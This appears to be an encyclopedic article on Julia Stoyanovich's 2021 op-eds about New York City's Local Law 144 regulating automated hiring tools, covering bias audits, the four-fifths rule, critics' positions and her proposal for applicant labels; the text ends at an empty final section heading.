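# Julia Stoyanovich's newspaper op-eds on regulating AI in hiring

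## The two articles and the New York City bill behind them

Automated hiring tools are programs that score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants. Companies have bought them since the 1990s, and in greater numbers in the 2010s, to find and sort candidates faster and with less paperwork. In 2021 Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), published two newspaper articles about what employers and software vendors owe the people these tools evaluate. She wrote the first with Alexandra Reeve Givens and Hilke Schellmann for The New York Times (March 17) and the second alone for The Wall Street Journal (September 22).

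Both articles concern a New York City Council bill, Int 1894, which became Local Law 144 at the end of 2021. The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich*, Stoyanovich (2023) lists the two articles among her writings on the law's auditing and disclosure requirements.

### The authors and their arguments

Stoyanovich directs NYU's Center for Responsible AI. Her NYU Center for Data Science biography, *Julia Stoyanovich*, lists her fields as data management, algorithmic fairness, transparency and the legal compliance of AI systems. She was an assistant professor when the Times article came out and is now an associate professor of computer science and of data science.

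Before Stoyanovich took up the hiring bill, Mayor Bill de Blasio had appointed her to the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force. According to NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations*, the task force examined where and how city agencies use automated systems and what safeguards and recourse should accompany that use. It studied government software, not private hiring. NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Public Engagement Showreel*, a December 2020 report that she signed as co-director, says the task force made progress but did not get far with concrete recommendations. It presents Int 1894 as a chance to do better in one well-defined field.

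Keller (2021), in *Op-ed Proposes Measures to Mitigate Bias in the Use of A.I*, identifies Stoyanovich's co-author Givens as chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, and her co-author Schellmann as a reporter investigating artificial intelligence who also taught journalism at NYU.

The Times article is titled "We Need Laws to Take On Racism and Sexism in Hiring Technology." According to Keller's summary, it argues that software which pre-screens applicants for particular characteristics can worsen bias against people of color, women, people with disabilities and other marginalized groups. It therefore calls for legislation, and for a stronger Int 1894 that would cover every automated hiring tool used in the city, require that candidates be told in advance how a tool will screen them, and make audit results public. The subtitle, reproduced in NYU Tandon's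 *We Need Laws to Take On Racism and Sexism in Hiring Technology*, is milder than the title and states that AI "must not become a tool that exacerbates discrimination."

The Wall Street Journal article, "Hiring and AI: Let Job Candidates Know Why They Were Rejected," ran in the paper's Leadership report. NYU Tandon's *Hiring and AI* summarizes the article's proposal as a two-tiered system of labels. Applicants would first see a posting label listing the hiring criteria. Those the employer rejected would then get a decision label showing where they fell short or compared badly with others. The labels would also let managers see which factors the software relies on and decide whether to change them.

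### Where software acts in hiring

Hiring involves a series of decisions, and employers can use software in any of them. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) drew on a 2018 report by Bogen and Rieke for the research group Upturn, which described hiring as a funnel with four stages. In sourcing, employers attract candidates through advertisements, job postings and direct outreach. In screening, they assess experience, skills and other characteristics. They then assess candidates further and more individually in interviews, and in selection they decide whom to hire and at what pay. Stoyanovich told the council that nobody had surveyed the whole field, but she saw reason to believe that employers used automated tools widely at all four stages. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reported in *New York City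 Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* that employers used software to screen résumés, run assessments, and evaluate the faces, body language and voices of candidates on video.

At the sourcing stage, people may never learn that they weren't shown an advertisement. In 2015 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a program called AdFisher to simulate two groups of web users who differed only in gender and had both groups show an interest in jobs. Google then showed advertisements for a coaching service for highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Because the advertisements were for coaching rather than a vacancy, the experiment concerns who hears about opportunities and only indirectly who gets hired. A 2019 study of Facebook by Ali and colleagues, which Stoyanovich also presented to the council, is more directly relevant to hiring.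 It found that real job advertisements reached audiences skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser had chosen neutral targeting, partly because the platform predicted which users would find an advertisement relevant. An employer could therefore get a skewed pool of applicants without intending to.

For the interview stage, Stoyanovich cited 2014 reports that online personality tests disproportionately rejected people with depression or bipolar disorder, including people with the right skills for the job. She gave no separate example for final selection.

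Her example for screening is Amazon's résumé-rating program, which almost everyone in this debate cites. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built the program and then scrapped it. According to Stoyanovich, the company wanted it to make the workforce more diverse, but it did the opposite, marking down résumés that contained the word "women's," as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

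A hiring program can discriminate against women without anyone intending it, because it learns from examples. Its developers supply data on past applicants or present employees, and the program estimates which features of a résumé go along with success and scores new applicants by those features. If most of the successful examples are men, a word that appears mainly on women's résumés will go along with failure, and the program will count it against later applicants who use it, even if it is never told who is a woman. Insurance Journal's *New York City Aims to Be First to Rein in AI Hiring Tools* (2021) gives essentially this explanation for Amazon's tool, which it says favored men for technical roles in part because it compared candidates with the company's mostly male technical staff. Stoyanovich is slightly more cautious and calls biased training data the "most likely" cause.

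In an interview for *NYC May Regulate Hiring Algorithms. Here's What That Means* (Glover, 2021), Stoyanovich made the general point that data serve as a program's experience, and that a program cannot generalize beyond what its data contain. Just as someone who has seen only white swans will not guess that black ones exist, a program whose data include no Black women as chief executives will not predict that a Black woman would do well in the job.

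One abandoned program is weak evidence of how common such bias is among the products that vendors sell. But the case struck Stoyanovich because Amazon, as she told the council, had practically unlimited data, computing power and staff and still could not fix the problem by technical means alone.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Under American discrimination law, a practice that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact when it selects one protected group at a markedly lower rate than another, even if no one intended the difference. The usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group.

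Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 50 men and 35 women. The selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women. Men have the higher rate, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

That is below 0.80, the benchmark known as the four-fifths rule; 40 women would have had to pass to reach it. The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which cover tests and other ways of choosing staff. Employers and their lawyers had relied on the guidelines for more than four decades, according to *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

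The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for spotting results that deserve a closer look, not a definition of discrimination. An employer whose ratio falls below 0.80 may be able to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business, and an employer above 0.80 can still be found to have discriminated. Sample size also matters. A tool that passes 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women has a ratio of 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be luck. A tool that passes 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.84, which is above the threshold, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

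The ratio also does not measure validity, which is whether a tool measures what it claims to measure and predicts job performance. A program that passed applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 over enough applicants, but it would be worthless. Stoyanovich wanted auditors to check validity too, particularly whether a tool can pick promising candidates better than a coin flip.

The ratio can also be hard to calculate, because it requires knowing how many members of each group applied and how many got through. An employer may have those numbers for sex and race but often won't for disability, since many people with disabilities do not report them. This is one reason Stoyanovich calls disability discrimination notoriously hard to detect.

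### Int 1894 as introduced

Council member Laurie Cumbo, a Democrat, sponsored Int 1894, which was introduced in the City Council on February 27, 2020. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) called it an early response by a city to "hiring robots." Its one close forerunner, an Illinois law of August 2019, required employers that used AI to analyze video interviews to disclose this and get the applicant's consent. The New York bill went well beyond video. It covered "automated employment decision tools," its term for systems based on statistical theory, from linear regression to neural networks, that automatically filter candidates to establish a preferred one.

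In its first form the bill worked mainly on sellers. As Crowell & Moring set out its terms, a developer could sell a tool in the city only on three conditions:

- The tool had undergone a bias audit within the past year.
- The sale included a further audit every year at no extra cost, with the results going to the buyer.
- The buyer received a notice that the tool was subject to the law.

Employers would have a lighter duty. Within 30 days of using a tool on a candidate, they would have to tell the candidate that they had used it and which job qualifications or characteristics it had assessed. Violations would bring a penalty, and the law was to take effect on January 1, 2022.

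The bill described a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation" of whether a tool was likely to comply with the city's ban on employment discrimination. That ban covers disparate impact and applies to many traits, including age, race, gender, disability, marital status, caregiver status, sexual orientation and immigration status. The bill did not specify how to carry out the evaluation. Crowell & Moring noted that most private employers had no legal duty to collect demographic data on applicants, so for many of these traits an auditor would have lacked the counts needed to calculate an impact ratio. The firm's lawyers also found the notice to candidates vague. The bill left "qualifications or characteristics" undefined, and vendors did not ordinarily tell even their customers how their algorithms worked.

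Two other features of the draft help explain what the Times op-ed later called for. The draft made the audit a condition of sale, so a company that built a tool for its own use and never sold it, as Amazon did, would not have needed an audit. The draft also allowed notice to arrive up to 30 days after the screening, which was too late for an applicant who needed an accommodation or would have preferred not to go through the process at all.

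Stoyanovich still testified in favor of the bill. Her written statement is dated November 12, 2020, the day before the council's Committee on Technology held its hearing. The pandemic was in its first year, and in October the city had 553,900 fewer private-sector jobs than a year earlier, a drop of 13.5 percent. Her center expected employers to turn to software to handle the flood of applications. Some people argued that the city was too short of money to oversee hiring software. Stoyanovich replied that nobody would accept a bridge, a car or a medicine without knowing that it was safe and that it worked, and that she saw no reason to treat algorithms differently.

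She valued the bill most for the disclosure it would require. That autumn her center had run three online workshops on AI in hiring with the Queens Public Library. Nearly 100 people came, and many were surprised by how widely employers used the tools. Scofield (2021), in *New York City Proposes Bill to Regulate Algorithms Used in Hiring*, quotes her telling Wired magazine that she backed the bill because it would make employers tell people that a machine had helped to evaluate them, and so bring the public into the conversation. She told Glover that, as far as she knew, nobody had yet tried to make employers explain which criteria an algorithm had applied to an applicant. The decision label in her Wall Street Journal article is a more detailed version of that requirement.

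She was less confident about the audits. The bill set no criteria for them, and she warned the committee that without much more work they could become "a rubber stamp." Four months later, she and her co-authors argued in The New York Times for a stronger bill.

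## The New York Times case for a stronger law, and its critics

When the Times article appeared in March 2021, the council had not yet voted on Int 1894, which still mainly regulated the sale of hiring software. According to Keller's summary, Stoyanovich and her co-authors accepted the plan to make vendors audit their tools for bias and asked the council to add to it. Stoyanovich had already given much of the reasoning in her testimony and interviews.

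### Why the authors wanted compulsion

The argument begins with the claim that software can make existing bias worse. A program that has learned prejudice from past decisions applies it to every applicant at every employer that buys the program, while a prejudiced manager affects only the applicants that manager considers. Stoyanovich told Glover that hiring algorithms reflect how society already works, "scaled up and automated."

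Applicants can't see this happening. They learn that they were rejected, but not whether a program scored them, what it looked for or how other applicants did. Without that information they have little basis for a complaint, and discrimination law depends heavily on complaints. Stoyanovich didn't expect employers to disclose the information unless a law required them to.

The op-ed therefore calls for both audits and disclosure. An audit can reveal a pattern across hundreds of applicants that none of them could detect alone, while disclosure lets an applicant ask for an accommodation or contest a mistake. The three amendments in Keller's summary follow from this. They would give applicants notice before the screening instead of up to 30 days after it, cover every automated hiring tool used in the city instead of only those sold, and open audit results to the public instead of only to the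 buyer.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "worse," which implies a comparison with human recruiters. Amazon's abandoned program, the usual example, doesn't provide that comparison. Vendors argue the opposite, that software is easier to correct than people. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on who is right. If nobody outside the companies knows how the tools treat applicants, there is reason to make the companies find out and disclose it.

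### Who should audit, and against what standard

None of the three amendments settles who should carry out the audits. Stoyanovich had told Glover she feared that a company would audit its own software, clear the lowest threshold for non-discrimination and declare the product ready to use. She wanted third parties to do the audits, using criteria that the public, including members of marginalized groups, had helped to set. She had also asked the council for uniform criteria so that employers could compare tools before buying one.

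Stoyanovich wanted auditors to check much more than the impact ratio. She said they should ask whether each feature a program uses is relevant to the job, because a program can pick up a correlation that is only noise. Even a relevant feature can mean different things for different groups. For example, average math scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, differ between racial groups, a gap often attributed to inequalities early in life. And a tool that works on the population its developers tested may not work on New Yorkers.

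Twelve civil rights and labor groups had raised a related problem in a letter two days before the council's November 2020 hearing. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York civil rights and privacy group, published the letter as *Int. 1894-2020* (2020). Its co-signers included the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Legal Aid Society. The groups argued that no audit before a sale could establish compliance, because the city's law measures disparate impact against the applicants or available workforce for a particular job, which requires data from the employer. A tool might treat men and women alike in the vendor's test data and still reject women disproportionately at one warehouse. The groups also noted that the draft set no penalty for selling or using a tool that an audit had found biased. They asked for independent auditors, a broader definition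 of the tools and a right for applicants to sue, and said they could not support the bill as it stood.

The New York Civil Liberties Union, which signed that letter, also opposed the bill at the hearing. Schwarz (2020), in *Oversight and Regulation of Automated Decision Systems*, told the committee that vendors had a financial incentive to audit themselves or hire friendly auditors, and that the bill would give them cover to keep selling discriminatory systems. Stoyanovich agreed with much of this analysis but still supported the bill.

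### Age and disability

Stoyanovich later told the city that the most prominent thread in the comments on the Times article concerned age discrimination, which the article's title did not mention. She took the comments as a reason to extend audits to age. However, she gave no count, and people who comment on an opinion piece are not a representative sample of job applicants.

On February 16, a month before the article, 20 organizations had already raised the issue of disability in a letter to Cumbo, the bill's sponsor. Most were disability rights groups, and Givens's CDT also signed. The letter, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), puts the employment rate at about 34 percent for people with disabilities and 79 percent for people without. The signatories worried about tools that take their criteria from a model group of current employees. An applicant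 may lack the traits those employees share and still be able to do the job with a reasonable accommodation.

They did not think a statistical audit could solve this. Disabilities vary too much, and two people with the same disability may experience it differently, so there may be no group large or uniform enough to compare. They therefore argued that vendors should have to show how they designed their tools to deal with biases that an audit would miss. The groups also wanted notice before the evaluation, the right to switch to an alternative test without penalty, and an explanation of any rejection. The request for advance notice reappeared in the Times article.

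### The case for a moratorium

At the November 2020 hearing, S.T.O.P.'s founder, Albert Fox Cahn, warned that the bill might have "dire unintended consequences" if the council passed it unchanged (*Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, 2020). By April 2021, he and Justin Sherman, the group's technology adviser, had given up on amending it. They argued in *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring*, published in Fast Company, that a bad rule could be worse than none because it gives a false sense of accountability.

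Cahn and Sherman responded to the Times article's strategy without naming the article. They wrote that some advocates wanted to broaden the forms of discrimination covered, increase transparency, and regulate the use of tools as well as their sale. They thought too many problems would remain, because nobody knew whether bias audits worked and the bill let vendors decide what an audit meant. Pymetrics, a New York company that assesses applicants with online games, said it could remove bias from its models. Cahn and Sherman compared this claim to calling a car safe because the engine runs well, when the brakes or tires might still fail. They also argued that if companies could write weak rules for themselves in New York, they could do it elsewhere.

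Their alternative was a moratorium, under which employers would go back to manual methods until the city had a framework that worked. In S.T.O.P.'s *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, thirteen labor and civil society groups, including S.T.O.P., also asked for a moratorium in place of the bias audit.

Cahn and Sherman were right that the bill required a test nobody had defined, but their proposed moratorium has two problems. First, manual hiring has its own biases, and they offered no evidence that applicants would do better under it, though they conceded that a moratorium might slow down some helpful technology. Second, it is unclear how the science of auditing would mature while the tools were off the market. They welcomed voluntary audits, but vendors with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

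### Why Pymetrics supported the bill

Frida Polli, chief executive and co-founder of Pymetrics, told SHRM in December 2020 that she saw no reason why buyers shouldn't have clear information about bias in a hiring tool. She argued that developers can design an algorithm to reduce bias in ways that are impossible with a human mind, and that the proposed audits would hold algorithms to that higher standard.

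Her company also had a commercial interest in the law. O'Brien (2021), in the Associated Press report *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, says that Pymetrics lobbied for the legislation, which favored companies that, like Pymetrics, already published fairness audits. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Pymetrics had hired a Northeastern University team to check its tests for disparate impact by race and gender. A rule requiring everyone to do this would cost Pymetrics little and its less prepared competitors more.

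Like Pymetrics, the chief executive of HiredScore, another New York vendor, supported setting standards. HireVue, which runs video interviews, welcomed the final bill, and the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce didn't expect it to burden employers. Cahn and Sherman took the industry's support as a sign that financial interests were behind the bill. It could equally mean that better vendors wanted to distinguish themselves from worse ones. Which reading is right depends on whether the bill's text would let a poor tool pass the audit.

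### What the council passed

The council passed a rewritten bill on November 10, 2021, by 38 votes to 4. It became law on December 13, when Mayor de Blasio returned it unsigned. The law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021), adopts much of what was proposed in the Times article.

**Advance notice.** An employer must give applicants at least ten business days' notice that it will use a tool, and tell them which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will use. This is a clear gain over the 2020 draft, but the duty covers only applicants who live in the city, and the law doesn't require an employer to explain how the tool turns those characteristics into a score. If the employer's website doesn't give the type and source of the data, applicants can ask for this information in writing. The notice must also let them request an accommodation or another selection process,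 but the law doesn't require the employer to grant the request. OnLabor's *New York City Takes First Step Towards Regulating Automated Hiring* warns that applicants who opt out may lose their chance at the job.

**Every tool used in the city.** The law now governs the use of tools instead of their sale. It forbids any employer to use an unaudited tool, wherever the tool came from, and has no exemption for tools that large companies build for themselves, although O'Brien reported that the audits probably wouldn't affect those. The law still doesn't cover every tool. It applies only to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer can say that its software isn't covered because it only informs a recruiter who decides independently. The law also covers only the screening of candidates for jobs and of employees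 for promotion, whereas the 2020 draft covered any term or condition of employment, which could include pay.

Before using a tool, an employer must post online a summary of the tool's latest bias audit. The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain, and the employer can keep the full audit private.

The law also adopts Stoyanovich's demand for third-party audits, at least in name, by requiring "an independent auditor." But it doesn't define independence, set the uniform criteria she wanted, or set a pass mark. It requires only that a tool have been audited within the past year and that a summary be published, though O'Brien described the bill as banning tools unless an audit could show that they wouldn't discriminate. According to Stoyanovich's NYU Center for Responsible AI, witnesses it had helped to recruit for the 2020 hearing asked for audits that would decide whether employers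 could legally use a tool.

The council also narrowed the audit. The 2020 draft required testing for every trait in the city's discrimination law, including age and disability. The final law requires testing only for the categories that large employers already report to the federal government, which are race, ethnicity and sex, though auditors may test for more. None of the three amendments in Keller's summary concerns the list of traits, perhaps because the list in the published draft was already long.

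Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is over 40. For each sex, the tool passes 30 of the 50 younger applicants but only 10 of the 50 older ones. Forty men and 40 women get through, so the impact ratio for sex is a perfect 1.00. But only 20 older applicants get through, compared with 60 younger ones, so the impact ratio for age is 0.33. An employer could publish the first figure, omit the second and still comply with Local Law 144.

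The penalty is at most $500 for a first offense and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000. Missing notices are separate violations too, and if a tribunal counted each applicant, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 people could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars. The greater doubt was whether anyone would collect the penalties, since the law leaves enforcement to the city's lawyers and gives applicants no new right to sue, though it preserves their existing rights.

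### How the co-authors judged the law

Givens told O'Brien that auditing for bias was a good approach, but that the city had chosen a weak and vague standard that could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. A newsletter from her organization, the Center for Democracy & Technology, *Flawed NYC AI Hiring Bill is a Cautionary Tale* (2021), says that the council watered the bill down at the last minute behind closed doors, and calls the decision to audit for some kinds of discrimination and not others "a toxic step." It also says that late changes removed provisions on rulemaking and enforcement. The final text mentions rules in its penalty clause, and the city later wrote some, but the text doesn't explicitly instruct any agency to write them. The newsletter advises other governments not to copy the law.

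Stoyanovich found many of the same faults. She told O'Brien that the requirements for vendors were rudimentary and "very easy to meet." Speaking to Vanian (2021), in *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning*, she regretted that the audits wouldn't expose bias against older applicants and people with disabilities. But she called the bill a "big deal" because it was the first attempt by any U.S. government to regulate automated decision systems in hiring, and she expected it to reveal how widely employers in the city used these tools. In NYU Tandon's *New York City to require bias audits of AI-type HR technology*, she credits the law with supporting informed consent and limited recourse. Overall, she says in NYU Tandon's *New York City moves to regulate how AI is used in hiring*, the law has loopholes but is "much better than not having a law," and governments learn how to regulate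 only by trying.

CDT and Stoyanovich differed mostly because they were judging different halves of the law. CDT concentrated on the audits, which the council had weakened, while Stoyanovich put more value on the notices, which it had strengthened. She told the city in 2023 that bias audits were not, in her opinion, the law's most important part.

### When a weak rule teaches, and when it legitimizes

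The mayor had a month after the vote to sign or veto the bill, and Cahn wanted a veto. In Gotham Gazette's *Mayor Must Veto Bill Passed by City Council*, he and Evan Enzer, a legal fellow at S.T.O.P., predicted that vendors would tell employers they could safely automate as long as they met the new rules. They expected that more companies would then use biased software than if the city had done nothing.

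This could happen if buyers mistake an audit for approval. The risk is greatest where a rule has no pass mark and the published summary leaves out whole groups, and Local Law 144 has both defects. A column carried by ArcaMax warns that any careless audit can become a box-checking exercise that legitimizes a discriminatory system. NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools* reports that Stoyanovich herself came to worry that lax audits could lead to "fairwashing," a stamp of approval for programs little better than a random choice.

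An audit gives a vendor less legal protection than reputational protection, since Local Law 144 leaves applicants' other legal claims intact. The harm Cahn and Enzer predicted also depends on employers adopting tools they would otherwise have avoided. By their own figure, 55 percent of companies worldwide already used AI to hire or evaluate people. The more companies already use these tools, the fewer a misleading audit can persuade to start, and the more there is to gain from finding out what the tools do.

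Regulators can learn from a weak rule if it produces new facts and they can tell when it is failing. Local Law 144 was better designed to reveal its failures than to produce new facts. Employers must post their audits publicly, so outsiders could look for them, and *Null Compliance* (2024) found audits from only 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. But an employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law or may have no tool the law covers, so the city can't learn from the count how these tools are used, which Stoyanovich had hoped it would. Regulators would have learned more from a public register of every tool, including those an employer considered exempt, even without a stricter audit.

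Both sides were also guessing about what would have followed a veto. The next council might have passed a stronger bill, or it might have passed nothing, leaving applicants without even the notices that Local Law 144 requires. After the law passed, the New York Civil Liberties Union used the city's rulemaking to press for stronger protections (Schwarz, *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*). In October 2023, CDT's Matthew Scherer told the state legislature in *The Promise and the Peril of AI in the Workplace* that the city's law was "wholly inadequate". He recommended a state Senate bill, S. 7623, with stronger disclosure rules and outright bans on some harmful uses. These efforts give some support to Stoyanovich's view that a flawed law can be a step toward a better one, though CDT had identified most of the flaws from the law's text in 2021, before anyone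 had tried to enforce it.

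## The Wall Street Journal proposal to tell applicants why they were rejected

Stoyanovich's Wall Street Journal article appeared seven weeks before the council passed Local Law 144. It was about what an employer owes an individual rejected applicant, whereas bias audits are about groups. The law requires advance notices, which meet part of her proposal, but it doesn't make employers explain a rejection.

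Upturn (2018) found that hiring tools often automated rejections, usually early in the process, but rarely automated the decision to hire someone.

### The two labels

Stoyanovich gave more detail about the two labels in testimony to the city in June 2022. After reading the posting label, applicants could give informed consent to the screening, opt out of part of it, or ask for an accommodation. The decision label would show how a rejected applicant compared with the requirements and with other applicants, and would also show how the software had extracted the applicant's information.

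The proposal is modeled on the nutrition label on food, which gives shoppers standard information about what they are buying. In her 2020 testimony, Stoyanovich had already set three criteria for a hiring label. It should be comprehensible, meaning short, simple and clear. It should be actionable, so that an applicant who learns that a certificate would have helped can take the exam. And it should be comparable, so that applicants can see how they stand with different vendors and for different jobs.

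The food analogy is weakest on comparability. A gram of sugar is the same in every product, but two vendors' scores for "communication skills" may measure different things, even if they are printed in the same format. A label could also accurately describe a worthless tool, so it can't replace proof that the tool works. In NYU Tandon's *An AI start-op boomed, but now it faces a slowing economy*, Stoyanovich advises employers not to use a screening tool without such proof.

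Suppose that Ana, an invented applicant with low vision, applies for a bookkeeping job. The posting label lists two years of experience, a payroll certificate (preferred but not required) and a timed online test. It also explains that software will read her experience from her résumé. Ana asks for extra time on the test and gets it. The employer advances 20 of 140 applicants, and Ana isn't one of them. Her decision label looks like this:

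| Criterion | Ana | The 20 who advanced | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (24 months required) | 9 months | Median of 40 months | Job dates in the résumé |
| Payroll certificate (preferred) | None | 12 had one | Résumé |
| Online test (70 to pass) | 82 | Median of 78 | Test with extra time |

In fact Ana has 45 months of experience. The software missed a three-year job because her résumé listed it in a second column. The label shows her the wrong figure and its source, so she can send the correct dates and ask the employer to reconsider. She can also decide whether the certificate is worth getting. If the employer had written only that she lacked experience, she couldn't have known whether its standard was strict or the software had misread her résumé.

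Stoyanovich wanted applicants to be able to correct and contest the information, but a label that arrives with a final rejection may come too late for that, because a correction is useful only if the job is still open. A short delay between the label and the final decision would make the label much more useful.

Mistakes like the one in Ana's case also happen without software. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) quotes a job seeker who was turned down three times for a manager's job. The applicant eventually reached the hiring manager through LinkedIn, who said the recruiter had seen no experience of managing people. The applicant had that experience, but the recruiter didn't understand what a senior staff engineer does.

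The posting label matters most to people who may need a different process, because they can hardly ask for an accommodation for a test they don't know about. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) reports that its blind and low-vision participants were judged by standards they couldn't fully detect, which relied on cues they might not perceive.

Opting out is harder to guarantee. In Littler's *If Humans Won't Read Your Résumé, Should You Let the Robot?*, the employment lawyer Niloy Ray says that American employers need to offer an alternative to AI-driven hiring only when a disability entitles the applicant to one. Employers may also draw conclusions about applicants from whether they opt out. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi on what applicants reveal about themselves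 when they choose between a human and an AI interviewer.

### The case to employers

Stoyanovich also presented the labels as useful to employers. According to NYU Tandon, she argued that employers often don't know what data their screening software uses or how it reaches a result, and that they could learn both from the labels.

Some evidence suggests that employers need this. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, 88 percent of whom agreed that screening removes qualified candidates whose résumés don't exactly match the job description. A manager who saw Ana's label might notice that the software had been rejecting good bookkeepers because it couldn't read two-column résumés. Stoyanovich later worked on a study, led by Mona Sloane, that proposed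 a similar label for recruiters. The label would show the criteria behind LinkedIn's search results, according to NYU Tandon's *LinkedIn Recruiter needs a 'nutrition label,' researchers say*.

In the Journal article, Stoyanovich also proposed limiting what employers hand over to software. She thought AI could match applicants to clear requirements but "cannot exercise discretion or apply subjective judgment." She hoped the labels would help people agree on which decisions to leave to AI.

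The first half of this is easier to defend than the second. Language models now write assessments of applicants that read much like a recruiter's, so what matters is whether those assessments are any good. Human judgment isn't a safe default either. *Hiring algorithms and choice*, an article that defends interviews, concedes that a large body of evidence shows interviewers predict performance badly and overrate their ability to do it. Still, a clear requirement has an advantage whoever judges better, because an applicant can check whether the employer applied it correctly.

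### Four objections

The article drew few published replies. One is *Getting hired by a bot is unsettling*, a sympathetic post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day in which a student, Savanah Needham, worries about having to convince a robot that she is "normal." The serious objections come from the wider debate about explaining automated decisions.

One objection is that applicants who know the criteria will game them. This matters more for criteria they can meet by rewording a résumé, such as using the word "leadership," than for criteria such as holding a nursing license. If a few added words can fool a tool, the employer has a bad tool and is better off finding out. Better writing alone does affect who gets work. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a field experiment in which software that improved job seekers' writing raised their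 chance of getting hired by 8 percent, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. The software helped with style on a freelance platform, so the experiment can't show what happens when people invent qualifications.

Recruiters seem to want clear criteria. Lashkari and Cheng (2023), in *Finding the Magic Sauce*, interviewed ten recruiters and eight job seekers in the technology industry, and both groups said it was important to clarify what a position requires. Employers would still have to keep test questions and exact scoring weights private, but neither label needs to include them.

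Vendors may answer that even the factors are trade secrets. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) argues that software companies use trade secret law to avoid accountability. But a label can explain a great deal without revealing the program. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) recommends counterfactual explanations, which show how a small change in the input would have changed the result. Ana could learn that she would have advanced with 24 months of experience, but not how the software weighs anything else.

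European law already limits companies' ability to withhold information by claiming trade secrecy. In a February 2025 case about automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

Employers' fear of questions and lawsuits may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. In *Didn't Get the Job?*, which draws on another Wall Street Journal report, management professor Dr. John Sullivan suggests that companies send applicants the scores their software has already calculated. None of the companies he advised to do this had done it, because they feared more questions. Their fear is reasonable, since an applicant can dispute a written reason, and a careless one can become evidence in a lawsuit.

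But employers and vendors already face lawsuits without telling applicants why they were rejected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that a court has preliminarily certified a nationwide age-discrimination collective action over screening software in the Workday case. In *The algorithm ate my residency and other stories for employers* (2026), a law firm gives litigation as the reason employers should worry about opaque hiring tools. Some extra lawsuits would also be a benefit of the labels, because they would come from people who had learned that an employer broke the law.

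The hardest objection to answer is that the explanation may be false. Many explanation methods estimate after the fact which inputs mattered to a result, and they can credit the wrong one when several inputs are correlated. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the example of Amazon's abandoned résumé program. It argues that such a method would have attributed rejections to neutral-looking features, such as technical skills and university rankings, and hidden the gender signal behind them. A rejected woman would have received a decision label with advice to improve her technical skills.

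One remedy is to test the explanation by changing the input and rerunning the program. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes this test for bias. Its method measures how many points protected attributes added to or subtracted from each applicant's score, and flags the decisions they changed. Losing two points changes the outcome for an applicant who missed the cutoff by one point, but not for one who missed it by 20.

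The test can miss a penalty if the auditor doesn't think to change the detail that triggers it. For example, switching an applicant's recorded sex from female to male won't expose a penalty for the words "women's chess club" unless the auditor changes those words too. The safest labels would describe rules the software applies, such as a minimum of 24 months' experience. This is another reason to prefer Stoyanovich's clear requirements to a complex overall score.

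### The precedent in lending

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant scored too low on its credit scoring system, but it doesn't have to disclose the formula or describe how each factor counted against the applicant. The official commentary says a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

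Lenders have therefore used scoring formulas for decades while being required to give reasons, which weakens the claim that trade secrets or lawsuits make giving reasons unworkable. Hiring is harder in one respect, because a lender can approve everyone who meets its standard, while an employer with one vacancy must turn away people who meet every requirement. "Insufficient income" can fully explain a refused loan, but an applicant who had all the required experience and was still rejected needs to know how the others compared.

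The comparison with successful candidates is the most ambitious part of the decision label and the least like what lenders provide. It is also harder to act on, because the next vacancy will attract different competitors. If only three people applied, a summary of the successful candidates could reveal private information about one of them.

### What experiments with job seekers found

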